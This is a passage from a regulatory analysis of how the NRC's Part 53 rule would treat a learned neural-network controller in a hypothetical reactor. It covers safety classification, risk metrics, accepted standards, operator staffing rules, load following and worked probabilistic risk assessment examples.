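The NRC added the word "exclusively" in the final version to distinguish this requirement from the older single-failure criterion. A component may have no spare if the plant does not depend on it alone. In the invented plant, one network on one computer could run the backup loop, because the air ducts would still be available if it failed. IEEE 603, a standard the older rules make binding, would not allow this in a safety system.

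Some supporters of the new rule think paragraph (c) is still too rigid. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53: A Viable Licensing Pathway for New Reactors* (2026) argues that the paragraph can force designers of very safe reactors to add layers that complicate the plant without materially changing the risk. The NRC has softened the requirement a little by letting applicants take credit for a design's inherent characteristics.

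The rule could give a company a reason to add a learned component. Even if the air ducts were so reliable that the company saw no need for a backup loop, the rule would probably still require something besides the ducts, and a pump with a learned controller might be a cheap way to provide it. But the pump would have to be independent of the ducts. If the ducts had shutters that opened on a signal from a temperature sensor, and the pump's controller read the same sensor, one bad sensor could disable both.

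### One controller in three classes

Section 53.460 requires the applicant to sort all equipment into three classes. Equipment is *safety-related* (SR) if the applicant relies on it to meet the 25-rem criteria. It is *non-safety-related but safety-significant* (NSRSS) if it has no role in meeting those criteria but the plant relies on it for adequate defence in depth or for functions that matter to risk. All other equipment is *non-safety-significant*. The learned controller could fall into any of these classes, depending on what else is in the plant.

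**In the plant as described, the controller is NSRSS.** Suppose the dose at the boundary is 2 rem when only the air ducts work. The ducts alone satisfy Section 53.210, so they are safety-related and the backup loop does not have to be. But the company needs the loop to meet its risk target, so the loop and its controller are NSRSS.

The company must first define what the controller has to achieve, for example starting the pump within a minute and keeping the vessel below a certain temperature. Under Section 53.440(a), it must then use analysis, testing, prototypes or operating experience to demonstrate that the controller does this. The demonstration has to consider effects elsewhere in the plant.

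Each kind of evidence has a weakness when applied to a network. A first-of-a-kind plant has no operating experience. A prototype can show that the network works with real pumps and sensors, but nobody will put the prototype through many real accidents. Analysis and testing rely heavily on simulation. If the company uses its simulator to model the plant's physics in the safety analysis, Section 53.450(d) requires the company to qualify the simulator for the range of conditions being analyzed. The NRC told commenters that an applicant should not present a code it cannot validate across that range. The company would probably need to combine simulation of rare conditions with a prototype to check that the simulator is realistic.

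The controller also needs "special treatment", which means measures beyond buying, installing and maintaining good commercial equipment. These may include selected requirements from Appendix B to Part 50, the NRC's quality assurance criteria, where the applicant needs them to address performance, reliability or uncertainty. For a network, it might be sensible to select the requirements for design control (including control of the training data), test control and record-keeping. Because uncertainty is one reason to apply Appendix B, a learned controller will probably have to meet more of its requirements than a conventional controller doing the same job.

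Two commenters worried that, without a clear statement of how the classes differ, NSRSS equipment could face the same burden as safety-related equipment. The NRC replied that it expects to treat the two differently where appropriate. But there is still no list of treatments for NSRSS equipment in general, or for a network in that class. In early 2025, Dennis said that the NRC was working out whether to address "targeted areas" of AI use and what evidence an applicant would need to prove that AI was safe and secure enough, according to Nextgov.

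**If the company adds another backup loop, the controller can become non-safety-significant.** A conventional loop that fails once in 100 demands would bring the frequency of losing all cooling to 0.1 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, without counting the learned loop. The company could then use the network only to reduce pump wear, and ordinary commercial quality would be enough. The definitions of event sequences include the expected response of all equipment, whatever its class, so the company would still have to check that the network cannot do harm, for instance by emptying a tank that both loops share.

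**If the company makes the reactor much more powerful, the controller may have to be safety-related.** Suppose the air ducts can no longer carry away enough heat. An accident analysis without the backup loop now gives 40 rem, which is over the limit, so the loop has to be safety-related. If the network alone decides whether the pump starts, the network has to be safety-related too. The requirements then become much heavier:

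| | Non-safety-significant | NSRSS | Safety-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration under 53.440(a) | Not for accident functions | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus standards accepted by the NRC | Not required | Not required | Required "wherever applicable" |
| Appendix B quality assurance | Not required | Selected parts, where needed | All applicable parts |
| Credit in the analysis of design-basis accidents | No | No | Yes |
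| Limits during operation | None for safety | Control measures | Control measures and technical specifications |

Technical specifications are operating limits that form part of the plant's licence. The safety-related controller would also need protection against earthquakes, floods and other external hazards up to the levels set for the site.

The company can avoid most of this by splitting the job between the network and a simple safety-related switch. The switch could start the pump at full flow when the vessel reaches a set temperature. The network could start the pump earlier or adjust the flow, but it could not keep the pump off once the switch had acted. The accident analysis would then rely on the switch, and the network could return to a lower class. The NRC has confirmed that applicants have flexibility in choosing which features to make safety-related. Most designers would probably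 choose this split, since the switch is cheap and the network would still do nearly all of its useful work.

### The dispute over risk metrics

Whether a controller belongs in the middle safety class depends partly on how much it affects risk. Part 53 does not specify how to measure that effect, and Section 53.220(b) leaves the applicant to propose the metrics and objectives.

The most familiar option comes from the NRC's 1986 safety goals, under which nuclear plants should not add significantly to the other risks people face. The numerical versions of these goals are that a person near the plant should have a risk of early death from an accident below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and a risk of eventual death from cancer below 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The NRC accepts these figures but does not require them.

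Suppose losing all cooling in the original plant would give the average person nearby a 1 in 100 chance of dying of cancer. With the learned controller, the risk from this sequence is 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year, a tenth of the cancer objective. Without the controller, the risk is ten times higher, 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which equals the entire objective.

Suppose the fuel retains its radioactive material so well that the chance of a fatal cancer after fuel damage is only 1 in 10,000. Even without the controller, the risk is then 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 per cent of the objective, so the controller hardly matters. But if the applicant used the frequency of fuel damage as the metric, the figures would still be 2 × 10⁻⁴ without the controller and 2 × 10⁻⁵ with it, and the controller would look important. The choice of metric can therefore affect the class of a learned component, although defence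 in depth might keep it in the middle class either way.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) points out that before Part 53, the NRC used such metrics to inform decisions but not as a formal licensing requirement. Commenters objected to the new requirement for different reasons. Some in the industry said that the existing metrics had taken years to develop and that no company could realistically invent a new one and get it approved within a single application. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to move the metrics out of the rule and into guidance. Another commenter called the requirement subjective and feared it would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. Another objected to the phrase "risk performance objective" because "performance" suggests something measurable, whereas quantitative risk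 is calculated.

The NRC kept the requirement. It argued that no single regulation determines whether a plant is "safe enough", and that without the metrics the framework would lose a foundational part. The Breakthrough Institute expects most applicants to fall back on established benchmarks, which would then become an unstated standard. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), released for comment in August, describes acceptable ways to develop metrics and objectives and may settle some of this.

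The critics have the better argument about predictability. A company with an unusual controller would be unwise to propose an unusual metric too, because it would have to defend both. But the lack of a fixed number does little harm to a plant whose risk is far below any plausible objective. The NRC agreed with commenters that a large margin can help determine how rigorous the analysis needs to be. A learned component in such a plant should be easier to justify.

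### The accident analysis and accepted standards

Much of the analysis for safety-related equipment remains deterministic. Under Section 53.450(f), the analyst selects accidents that could exceed the 25-rem criteria if nothing stopped them, and follows each one until the plant is in a safe, stable state. The analysis may rely only on safety-related equipment and human actions covered by the operating requirements, and it must show conservatively that doses stay within the limits.

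This analysis either credits the controller or does not. Confidence that the controller will work must come from the demonstration, standards and quality assurance that apply to its safety class.

Conservative assumptions are also harder to choose for a network than for a pump. An analyst can assume that a pump delivers its lowest allowed flow. But a network's worst response may occur at an ordinary combination of temperature and flow, so tests at the extremes may miss it. The analyst could assume the worst command that the hardware permits, but would then give no credit for anything the network has learned.

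Section 53.440(b) also requires designers of safety-related features to use, "wherever applicable", generally accepted consensus codes and standards that the NRC has endorsed or otherwise found acceptable. The proposed rule would have applied this requirement to the middle class too, but the NRC narrowed it after commenters pointed out that the only endorsed standards were for safety-related equipment. This is probably the most valuable change in the final rule for AI, because a learned controller in the middle class does not have to wait for an accepted standard.

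A safety-related learned component might have to wait a long time, because no consensus standard for AI in safety-related nuclear equipment appears to have the NRC's acceptance as of December 2026. Dennis reported in 2025 that existing AI standards did not readily fill the gaps in the NRC's guidance. On a page that uses the term "SI", and so dates from after the executive order of September 2026, the NRC still describes itself as helping to shape "emerging standards and guidance" with other countries' regulators. According to the NRC, a paper of principles for AI in nuclear applications covers matters such as AI architecture, management over the system's life and documentation, and has an annex of relevant standards. Such principles can guide a designer, but they are not a standard that an applicant can comply with.

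Part 53 does not define "wherever applicable," so it is unclear what the phrase requires if no AI standard exists. The standards the NRC has already endorsed for computers and safety systems seem to apply, because the network runs on a computer in a safety system. An applicant could argue that no accepted standard applies to a learned component, so the requirement has no effect on it. A reviewer is unlikely to agree that the endorsed standards stop applying because the software's logic came from training.

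A more plausible interpretation is that the existing standards apply to everything they can sensibly cover, such as the computer, its power supply and its separation from other equipment. For the learned behaviour itself, the applicant would have to rely on the demonstration under Section 53.440(a) and on Appendix B. The absence of an AI standard would then not prohibit a safety-related network, but the applicant would have to persuade the NRC from first principles, with no accepted method to cite. Using IEEE 603 as the accepted standard could also reintroduce the single-failure criterion, which Part 53 does not contain.

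Companies can submit a standard to the NRC for acceptance separately from a licence application, in a topical report, which covers a single technical subject and can be cited in later applications. The NRC also chose its wording so that standards from groups other than the recognized standards bodies could qualify. A group of reactor developers could therefore write a standard for learned controllers and ask the NRC to review it. The standard would still have to be "generally accepted", which is difficult while so few people have built such controllers.

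### More room, or the same barrier?

On an optimistic reading, the middle class, NSRSS, gives applicants new room to use AI. They can credit an AI controller in this class in the risk analysis without needing an accepted AI standard, a full Appendix B programme, redundant channels or any exemptions.

This is largely right, but the classes are not new. NEI 18-04 has the same three, and developers could already use it under Parts 50 and 52. When they did, the NRC had to decide case by case which of its technical requirements applied to each design. Part 53 instead writes the classes into the rule, so an applicant can start from them.

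Part 53 leaves the requirements for safety-related equipment mostly unchanged. The 25-rem figure matches the older rules, Appendix B comes directly from Part 50, and the accident analysis is still deterministic. The main change is that fewer components may be subject to these requirements, because a designer can choose a small set of simple or passive features to meet the 25-rem criteria and leave the rest outside the safety-related class.

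How much freedom a developer gains therefore depends more on the reactor than on the AI. A small plant that air can cool has many possible uses for a learned controller, while a large one that needs pumps to survive an accident has fewer, and its designer is nearly always better off putting a conventional switch in front of the network. Section 53.440(a) applies the same test to the middle class, NSRSS equipment, as to safety-related equipment, so the developer still has to show that the network works across the full range of conditions it could meet during the plant's life.

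## Can automation take over from the licensed operator?

Part 53 allows automation to do almost all the work of running a reactor, but every plant still needs licensed people who monitor the reactor and can shut it down. Plants differ in how much their safety depends on these operators. A plant that can get through the accidents in its safety analysis without human help may use operators with a less demanding licence. Learned components might extend automation to jobs that call for judgement, which simpler automation has mostly left to people.

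### Dividing the work

Part 53 defines automation as "a device or system that accomplishes (partially or fully) a function or task." This definition covers both thermostats and neural networks. The staffing rules, Sections 53.725 to 53.830, do not distinguish between software trained on data and software written line by line by an engineer.

Applicants for an operating or combined licence must explain how people and machines will share the work. Section 53.730(c) requires a "concept of operations" that sets out the roles of staff and automation and covers normal operation, emergencies, maintenance, modifications and testing. Section 53.730(d) also requires a function allocation, which assigns each safety function to human action, automation, active equipment, passive equipment, inherent characteristics of the design, or a combination of these.

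The invented plant from earlier has a main cooling loop, a backup loop that a neural network controls, and air ducts around the reactor vessel. In its function allocation, the company would assign heat removal partly to automation (the network), partly to active equipment (the pumps) and partly to passive equipment (the ducts). It would also have to state whether it expects anyone to start the backup pump by hand if the network fails to, and the answer can determine what kind of operators the plant needs.

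Parts 50 and 52 contain no direct equivalent of either requirement, and one commenter asked the NRC to delete both. The NRC refused, saying that its reviewers can make reasonable assumptions about how people run existing plants, which all work in much the same way, but not about new designs with unfamiliar approaches to automation. This seems fair, because without these documents a reviewer could not tell what a learned controller decides by itself and when a person is supposed to step in.

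Section 53.730(b) limits the role of software between the operators and the plant by requiring "direct indication" of the state of equipment that performs safety functions, such as whether a relief valve is open or closed. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a control room light showed only that the signal to close a relief valve had been sent, and the operators believed the valve had closed when it was stuck open. A learned model's estimate of a valve's position would probably not count as direct indication either, though no NRC ruling appears to settle this. The designer could still display the estimate next to the reading from a position sensor.

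### Who may move the controls

Under Part 53, a reactor's controls are the mechanisms whose manipulation "directly affects" its reactivity or power level. Only people with an operator's licence may manipulate them, apart from trainees and fuel handlers under supervision. Part 55, which covers operator licensing under the older rules, has the same definition, and 10 CFR 50.54(i) has nearly the same ban. The surrounding requirements differ more:

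| | Older rules (50.54 and Part 55) | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Operators and senior operators only | The same, or "generally licensed" operators at self-reliant plants |
| Other equipment that can affect power | Needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls | Needs a licensed operator monitoring the plant, except during load following |
| Location of operators | One at the controls and a senior operator in the control room while the reactor runs | No fixed place, but they must be able to start a shutdown from where they are |
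| Number of operators | Minimum numbers set by a table | A staffing plan that the applicant proposes and the NRC approves |
| Examinations | The NRC administers and grades the initial examination | The company may administer and grade it |

On the most natural reading of the rule, a learned controller that withdraws a control rod does not violate the ban on manipulating the controls without a licence, although the NRC does not appear to have ruled on this. The ban applies to "anyone", and the rule defines every kind of operator as an individual. Control systems at existing plants have also moved rods automatically for decades under nearly the same wording. On this reading, the controller is equipment, so it has to meet the requirements for its safety class but does not need to pass an operator's examination.

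A harder case is an unlicensed person who gives the controller orders. One commenter described staff who would choose a "state" or "mode" for the reactor and leave the rest to the plant. They would not handle the controls, make decisions from information about the reactor's condition, or do anything that affects safety. The NRC replied that this may be permissible if the equipment these people use does not count as controls and a licensed operator is monitoring the plant during any action that may affect reactivity.

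Much then depends on the word "directly". A button that raises a rod is clearly a control. A request for 70 per cent power affects the power less directly, because the automation can carry it out slowly, postpone it or reject it. If the NRC accepts this distinction, better automation could reduce the number of people who need a licence to give commands. But if the software carries out every command immediately, a command affects the power almost as directly as the button does, however the software was trained.

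#### Remote operation

The Nuclear Energy Institute asked for a way to run several remote plants from one control centre, with operator licences tied to a reactor design as well as a location. The NRC answered that the rule does not require the plants to be in one place. An operator can be licensed for all comparable units that one company holds licences for, and the NRC changed Section 53.785(b) to refer to a "facility or facilities". It rejected licences tied to a design alone, because two companies with the same reactor may have different procedures, training and operating limits. One crew could therefore, in principle, oversee a fleet of identical small reactors with learned controllers, if the staffing plan shows that the crew is large enough.

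Section 53.730(b)(8) requires every plant to let its licensed operators start a shutdown immediately from their location. The proposed rule applied this only to self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that operators at other plants might also be off site, and that a designer could leave them with no immediate way to stop the reactor. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement.

The text does not specify how the shutdown signal should travel. But if a learned component can delay or override the signal, the operators probably could not shut the reactor down "immediately". A designer would be wise to route the signal around that component. If the crew is remote, the ability to shut the reactor down also depends on the communications link.

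#### How many people, and which ones

The table in 50.54(m) requires at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift while a single-reactor plant is running. Part 53 has no such minimum. The applicant proposes the staffing numbers and, at plants that are not self-reliant, supports them with human-factors analysis. A learned component that reduces the operators' workload could help justify a smaller crew. One commenter, citing the management failures behind early nuclear accidents, wanted every shift to have an on-site manager with authority over all operations, but the NRC called this overly restrictive.

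The rule reserves one role for a human. Operators must be able to get help from someone with engineering expertise in situations that their procedures and training do not cover. The rule defines this expertise as familiarity with the plant plus a relevant bachelor's degree or a Professional Engineer's licence, so an AI assistant could not fill the role. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the degree requirement and wanted the help to be available remotely. The NRC kept the degree, arguing that novel incidents require an understanding of scientific fundamentals, but confirmed that the engineer may be off site. Operators might well need this help when a learned controller behaves oddly.

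### Load following

Load following under Part 53 covers only automatic changes in a plant's output. One commenter wanted the definition to include manual changes. The NRC declined because changing power manually is ordinary operator work that needs no extra rules.

The older rules have no equivalent provision. A signal from the grid that changed a reactor's power without an operator's consent would appear to breach 50.54(j). Section 53.740(f) permits it if at least one of the following can immediately refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation or that the condition of the equipment rules out:

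- an automatic protection system with stricter limits than the ones the plant normally relies on for protection,
- an automated control system, or
- a licensed operator.

The second option is where the staffing rules most clearly leave room for AI. The text does not require the control system to be conventional, or to be separate from the system that carries out the demands. On a literal reading, one learned controller could receive a demand for more power, assess whether it is safe, and carry it out or refuse it. No NRC ruling appears to confirm or reject this reading.

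In a hypothetical example, a plant is running at 60 per cent power and the grid operator asks for 100 per cent within five minutes. The fuel limits the increase to 4 percentage points a minute, and one of two feedwater pumps is out for repair, which limits the plant to 70 per cent. A protection system with stricter limits would act once the power rose too fast or too far. A control system could reject the request before changing the power and propose reaching 70 per cent in two and a half minutes instead. A learned model might do this well because the safe rate depends on how the reactor has run over the past day or so, whereas a fixed limit has to assume the worst case.

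If the model wrongly accepted the demand, the plant's ordinary protection system should still shut the reactor down. The likely result is lost electricity production and one more challenge to the safety systems. A company could reduce the problem cheaply by also using the first option, with a simple protection system set to act early.

During load following, Part 53 also drops the requirement in 53.740(e) that a licensed operator monitor the plant while other equipment that affects power is in use. Plants still need operators, because the staffing plan continues to apply and self-reliant plants must have enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually.

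NRC guidance could narrow the freedom that the rule's text allows. In the NRC's *Public Meeting to Discuss the Part 53 Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* (2025), a summary of sessions held in November 2024, staff said they were drafting guidance that would cover how fast power may change, the wear from repeated cycles, and the automation or protection system. An applicant who wants a learned controller to be the only system that refuses demands should expect questions on all three.

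### Five tests for a self-reliant plant

Part 53 divides plants into two classes. In a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", safety does not depend on operators acting during an accident. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". The Atomic Energy Act requires uniform conditions for operators within each class of facility, so the NRC had to create a separate class to offer some plants lighter conditions.

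One commenter objected that the staffing rules focused too much on operators and ignored how automated future reactors would be. The NRC replied that what matters is whether safe operation relies on the operator, not how autonomous the plant is. A highly automated plant can therefore be classed as interaction-dependent, for example if someone has to open a valve by hand in a rare accident, while a plant with little automation can be self-reliant if it stays safe without human action.

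To be self-reliant, a design must pass all five tests in Section 53.800(a):

1. It meets the safety criteria for accidents and other events without relying on human action to deal with them.
2. The risk analysis shows that it meets the evaluation criteria for the analyzed events, again without relying on human action.
3. The function allocation shows that no function required for safety relies on credited human action, meaning action that the safety case counts on.
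4. The plant's response relies only on features that credible human errors cannot disable, and that would not credibly need manual operation after equipment fails.
5. No important human action is needed for appropriate defence in depth.

A learned component can make a real difference to the first three tests. Suppose that the network in the invented plant fails to start the backup loop on six demands in ten, and that an operator then starts the pump by hand in five of those six cases. The loop as a whole still fails on one demand in ten, so the plant loses all cooling as rarely as before, 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per year, and meets its risk target. But it does so only because the analyst has counted on the operator. Without the operator, the same calculation gives

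0.1 × 0.002 × 0.6 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year,

which is too high for a dose of 40 rem. The plant fails the first two tests. If the developer improves the network until it fails only one time in ten by itself, the plant meets the target with no human help. The network has then taken over the operator's safety job, and nothing in the wording of these tests prevents that. The company still has to show that the new failure rate is right.

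The fourth test is harder to meet. A technician could load the wrong version of the network or leave it in test mode after maintenance. The designer would need engineered protections against these errors, such as a lock that accepts only approved files and a timer that ends test mode automatically. The designer would also have to show that nobody needs to start the pump by hand if the network's computer fails.

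It is less clear whether the test covers mistakes made in training the AI, such as wrongly labelled data. The text refers to "human errors" without limiting them to operators. But in the NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2023), staff described the criteria as limiting reliance on operator intervention and "susceptibility to operator errors". The narrower reading, which counts only operator errors, is more plausible. Almost any design flaw, whether in conventional software or a pipe, starts with somebody's mistake, and if all of these counted, hardly any plant could pass. Training errors would still matter to the risk analysis and to quality assurance.

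The NRC softened the fifth test after a commenter pointed out that the draft seemed to require every layer of defence to be independent of people. Operators may now contribute to defence in depth, as long as the plant does not need them for it. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted a time limit after which human actions would no longer count against a plant, suggesting seven days in one place and 72 hours in another. The NRC refused, so a plant must reach a defined end state with no credited human action, however long that takes.

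This would exclude some uses of AI. A learned controller might make a plant's batteries last long enough to run a cooling pump for four days, by which time the staff are supposed to connect a generator. The plant would not qualify even if the controller worked perfectly. But if the decay heat had fallen enough by the third day for air cooling to take over, the same controller could help the plant qualify.

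### Do the tests favour passive safety?

Both volumes of the NRC's replies list "AI" as an abbreviation, but the exchanges on staffing are about automation, autonomy and remote operation in general. It is therefore a matter of interpretation how the NRC would apply these tests to a learned mitigation system.

Two NRC actions suggest that automation can qualify. In 2023 the staff revised the criteria to rely less on terms such as "passive" and "inherent", which the advisory committee had found inconsistent. When a commenter asked whether every event needs human action unless the plant is fully automated, the NRC answered that a plant can rely on inherent characteristics or on automated systems. It let the applicant decide whether to meet the criteria through "automation, inherent design characteristics, or another method".

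A less encouraging reply concerns the fourth test, which mentions two ways to comply: equipment that works through inherent characteristics, and equipment with engineered protections against human failures. A commenter asked the NRC to add "digital software/controls" to the list. The NRC refused because this would not meet the test's intent, which is to ensure "highly robust mechanisms" against human error.

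These replies are compatible. A plant that includes software can pass, but software does not count as protection against human error just because it is software. A learned controller would have to qualify through the protections built around it.

The NRC staff have shown a similar preference for physical mechanisms elsewhere. Reactors that leave the factory with fuel inside need two independent physical mechanisms to prevent a chain reaction. At the November 2024 meeting, someone asked why software could not be used instead, and the staff answered that physical protection is the ultimate safety measure for nuclear processes. That answer concerned a different provision, but an applicant with a learned safety system should probably expect reviewers to have the same preference.

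In practice, the tests favour passive and inherent safety, even though the text doesn't require it. An air duct, for example, has no settings to get wrong and no file to load. The NRC expects many designers to pass by using inherent and highly reliable passive features to limit the human role. If those features are enough, the plant passes without AI, but if they fall far short, it needs an active system so reliable that nobody has to back it up, and that is very hard to show for a learned component.

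The best opportunity to replace the licensed operator with automation is at plants whose passive features are nearly enough to keep the reactor safe without one. Even there, a conventional controller will often be sufficient and much easier to justify. A learned system is worthwhile mainly when it replaces a judgement that used to need a person, such as working out from confusing readings which of two cooling routes is still intact.

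### Operators at a self-reliant plant

A plant that passes may use "generally licensed reactor operators". They do not apply to the NRC for individual licences, because Section 53.810 itself licenses anyone whose job at the plant may involve manipulating the controls, as long as they follow its restrictions. The company trains and examines them under NRC-approved programmes and sends the NRC a list of their names each year. Part 53 does not require them to have a medical examination, although drug and alcohol rules still apply. The NRC estimated that a plant would save about two million dollars by using them.

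These operators must be able to understand plant data, evaluate emergency conditions, decide whether equipment is fit for service, send out maintenance staff, notify the authorities and shut the reactor down. One commenter opposed the new class and wanted its operators to meet medical standards similar to those for other licensed operators. The NRC replied that operators in the new class have no expected role in fulfilling safety functions. Another commenter thought the simulator training requirement excessive for the same reason, but the NRC kept it.

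In November 2022, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that advises the NRC, recommended that the rule explicitly say a human will always oversee an operating reactor, as "a last line of defense independent of design features". The NRC staff agreed in February 2023 that licensed operators were important, but answered that the staffing requirements would already ensure that someone always oversees each plant. Some plants would have to demonstrate that their staffing was adequate, and others would have to meet prescribed minimums.

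The final staffing rules omit the committee's statement but require most of what it asked for, since operators must be able to start a shutdown and someone must continually monitor a self-reliant plant. The committee's idea is hard to reconcile with the fifth test, though, because a self-reliant plant may have a human as its last line of defence only if the plant does not need one.

This could be a weakness if the plant's safety case includes a learned component. Operators who almost never have to act may lose the skill to notice when the automation is wrong, and the risk analysis for a self-reliant plant takes no credit for them doing so. The committee's wording would have made operators' independence from the automation an explicit aim, but that wording alone would not keep them alert. Instruments that don't depend on the software and a shutdown switch that bypasses it would probably do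 more.

The first plants with learned safety systems may not use the lighter licences. At the November 2024 meeting, the NRC staff suggested that a company could seek a construction permit for the first reactor of a new design assuming conventional operators, then move to generally licensed operators for later reactors of that design. The staff also noted that the general licence does not exist under Parts 50 and 52. A company using those parts could ask for an exemption or a licence amendment but would face unresolved legal questions.

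A plant can also lose its basis for the lighter treatment. Section 53.805 requires the company to ensure that the design meets all five tests throughout operation, and the staff said in 2023 that a failure to do so would be a reportable event. If a company has relied on a learned component to pass those tests, evidence that the component fails more often than the analysis assumed could call into question the qualifications of everyone in the control room.

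## How would a learned component enter a probabilistic risk assessment?

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) requires a probability or frequency for every event it models. A learned component may lack the failure records used to estimate these numbers for pumps and valves. How much the missing number matters depends on the component's position in the plant.

### From event trees to minimal cut sets

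To find the probability of failure at a split in an event tree, the analyst draws a *fault tree*, which starts from the failed system and works backwards to the causes. An "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an "and" gate joins causes that must all occur. The analyst assigns probabilities directly to the *basic events* at the bottom of the tree, such as a stuck valve.

A hypothetical plant has three layers of protection against losing its main pumps. A learned controller lowers the reactor's power early. If it fails, a conventional protection system shuts the reactor down, and if that fails too, passive cooling can still carry the heat away. Radioactive material escapes only if all three fail. But the controller and the protection system read the same flow sensor.

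Call an error by the network N, a fault in the protection system's own logic R, a bad sensor S and a failure of passive cooling C. A release then requires

(N or S) and (R or S) and C,

which simplifies to

(S and C) or (N and R and C).

The combinations {S, C} and {N, R, C} are the *minimal cut sets*, meaning sets of basic events that are just enough to cause the failure. The set {N, S, C} would also cause a release, but it isn't minimal because S and C are enough without N.

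Suppose the pumps stop 0.1 times a year, N has a probability of 0.01, R and S have probabilities of 0.00005 each, and C has a probability of 0.001. The set {S, C} then contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹ per year and {N, R, C} contributes 5 × 10⁻¹¹. An analyst who overlooked the shared sensor and multiplied the failure probabilities of the three layers would get about 10⁻¹⁰ per year, 50 times too low. PRA software does this algebra for thousands of basic events, but it can only find connections that someone has put into the tree.

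### An extra layer or a replacement

A learned component can fail to act when the plant needs it, cause an event by acting wrongly, or mislead an operator or another system. Failure to act is the easiest of the three to calculate.

Give the controller its own sensor, so that the layers are independent, and call its probability of failure *p*. The protection system fails once in 10,000 demands (0.0001) and passive cooling once in 1,000 (0.001). With the controller as an extra layer, the frequency of a release is

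0.1 × *p* × 0.0001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁸ × *p* per year.

Even if the controller always fails (*p* = 1), the frequency is only 10⁻⁸ per year (once in 100 million years), the same as for a plant with no learned controller, so the assessment doesn't need an estimate of *p*.

Now let the controller replace the conventional protection system. The frequency becomes

0.1 × *p* × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴ × *p* per year.

The controller must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands to match the system it replaced. If its probability of failure on demand, *p*, is 0.01, the sequence frequency is 10⁻⁶ per year, a hundred times that of the conventional plant. The sequence falls below the NRC's example range for "very unlikely" events only if *p* is under 0.005. Justifying the same network, with the same unknown *p*, is easy in one plant and very hard in the other.

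Analysts express this difference with importance measures. The *Fussell-Vesely importance* of a component is the share of the plant's total risk that comes from cut sets containing it. Its *risk achievement worth* is the total risk if the component always failed, divided by the total risk as estimated.

For this one sequence, with *p* = 0.01, the Fussell-Vesely importance is 1 and the risk achievement worth is 100 in both plants. These measures become useful when the analyst includes the rest of the plant's risk. Suppose all other accidents together lead to a release 10⁻⁶ times a year.

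| With *p* = 0.01 | Extra layer | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of this sequence per year | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Frequency if the controller always fails | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Risk achievement worth | 1.01 | 50.5 |

The numerator of risk achievement worth assumes that the component fails, so it does not depend on the unknown *p*, but the denominator does. If the replacement controller failed half the time, its risk achievement worth would drop from 50.5 to about 2, because the baseline frequency would already be high. For a learned component, the frequency with *p* = 1 is probably the most useful single result, and an analyst should report it alongside the ratios.

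### Wrong actions and wrong advice

Setting *p* to 1 assumes that the controller never acts, which leaves the other layers able to function. It does not account for the accidents a controller can start by acting wrongly.

Suppose that once every five years the extra-layer controller misinterprets its readings in a healthy plant and stops the pumps. It offers no protection against an event it has itself caused, so these events add

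0.2 × 0.0001 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per year.

That is twice the frequency of a release in the plant without the controller. Even if the controller handles every other pump failure perfectly, adding this safety layer doubles the risk from this accident, though the total is still tiny. A hardware limit on what the controller can command may therefore reduce the risk more than a better network would. The analyst needs a frequency per year here, which, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

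Conventional digital equipment already causes unexpected reactor shutdowns. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) reviewed US operating experience for Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC. They attributed 19 unexpected shutdowns between 2016 and 2023, about 5.6 per cent of the total, to digital failures. Recurring failure modes included loss of function, but also spurious operation and incorrect output, which a fault tree that lists only "fails to operate" would miss.

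Bad advice enters the PRA through the probability of human error. Suppose that operators misdiagnose a certain accident one time in 100. The company gives them a model that is right in 95 per cent of such accidents. When it is right, they misdiagnose only one time in 500. When it is wrong, they follow it half the time and otherwise diagnose the accident correctly. The new probability of error is

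0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.027,

so a model that is usually right has nearly tripled the error rate. If the operators followed wrong advice only one time in ten, the figure would be about 0.007, better than with no model at all.

A PRA therefore needs more than the model's accuracy. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, describes "miscalibrated trust", in which people trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that gives right answers. Bye expects most modern methods of human reliability analysis to still work with AI, because they start from the human's role rather than how the technology works. This is plausible for the structure of the analysis, but the "half the time" figure in the example would have to come from watching real crews use the model in a simulator.

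A learned component can give equipment wrong information in the same way. If a network estimates a temperature that nobody can measure directly, and both a pump controller and an alarm use the estimate, one wrong estimate can leave the pump off and the alarm silent.

### When the layers fail together

Return to the plant with the controller as an extra layer and let *p* be 0.01. If the layers are independent, the controller and the conventional protection both fail in 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶ of the events. Now suppose that the protection system fails in 10 per cent of the cases in which the controller fails. The joint probability is

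0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³,

a thousand times higher. With passive cooling still independent, the frequency of a release rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷ per year.

This is ten times worse than having no learned controller. The earlier result, that even a useless controller leaves the frequency at 10⁻⁸, assumed that the protection system has a failure probability of 0.0001. That assumption no longer holds, because if the protection system fails together with the controller in one event out of 1,000, it fails in at least one event out of 1,000 overall. If its overall failure probability were 0.0001, it could fail in at most 1 per cent of the controller's failures, and the joint probability could not exceed 10⁻⁴.

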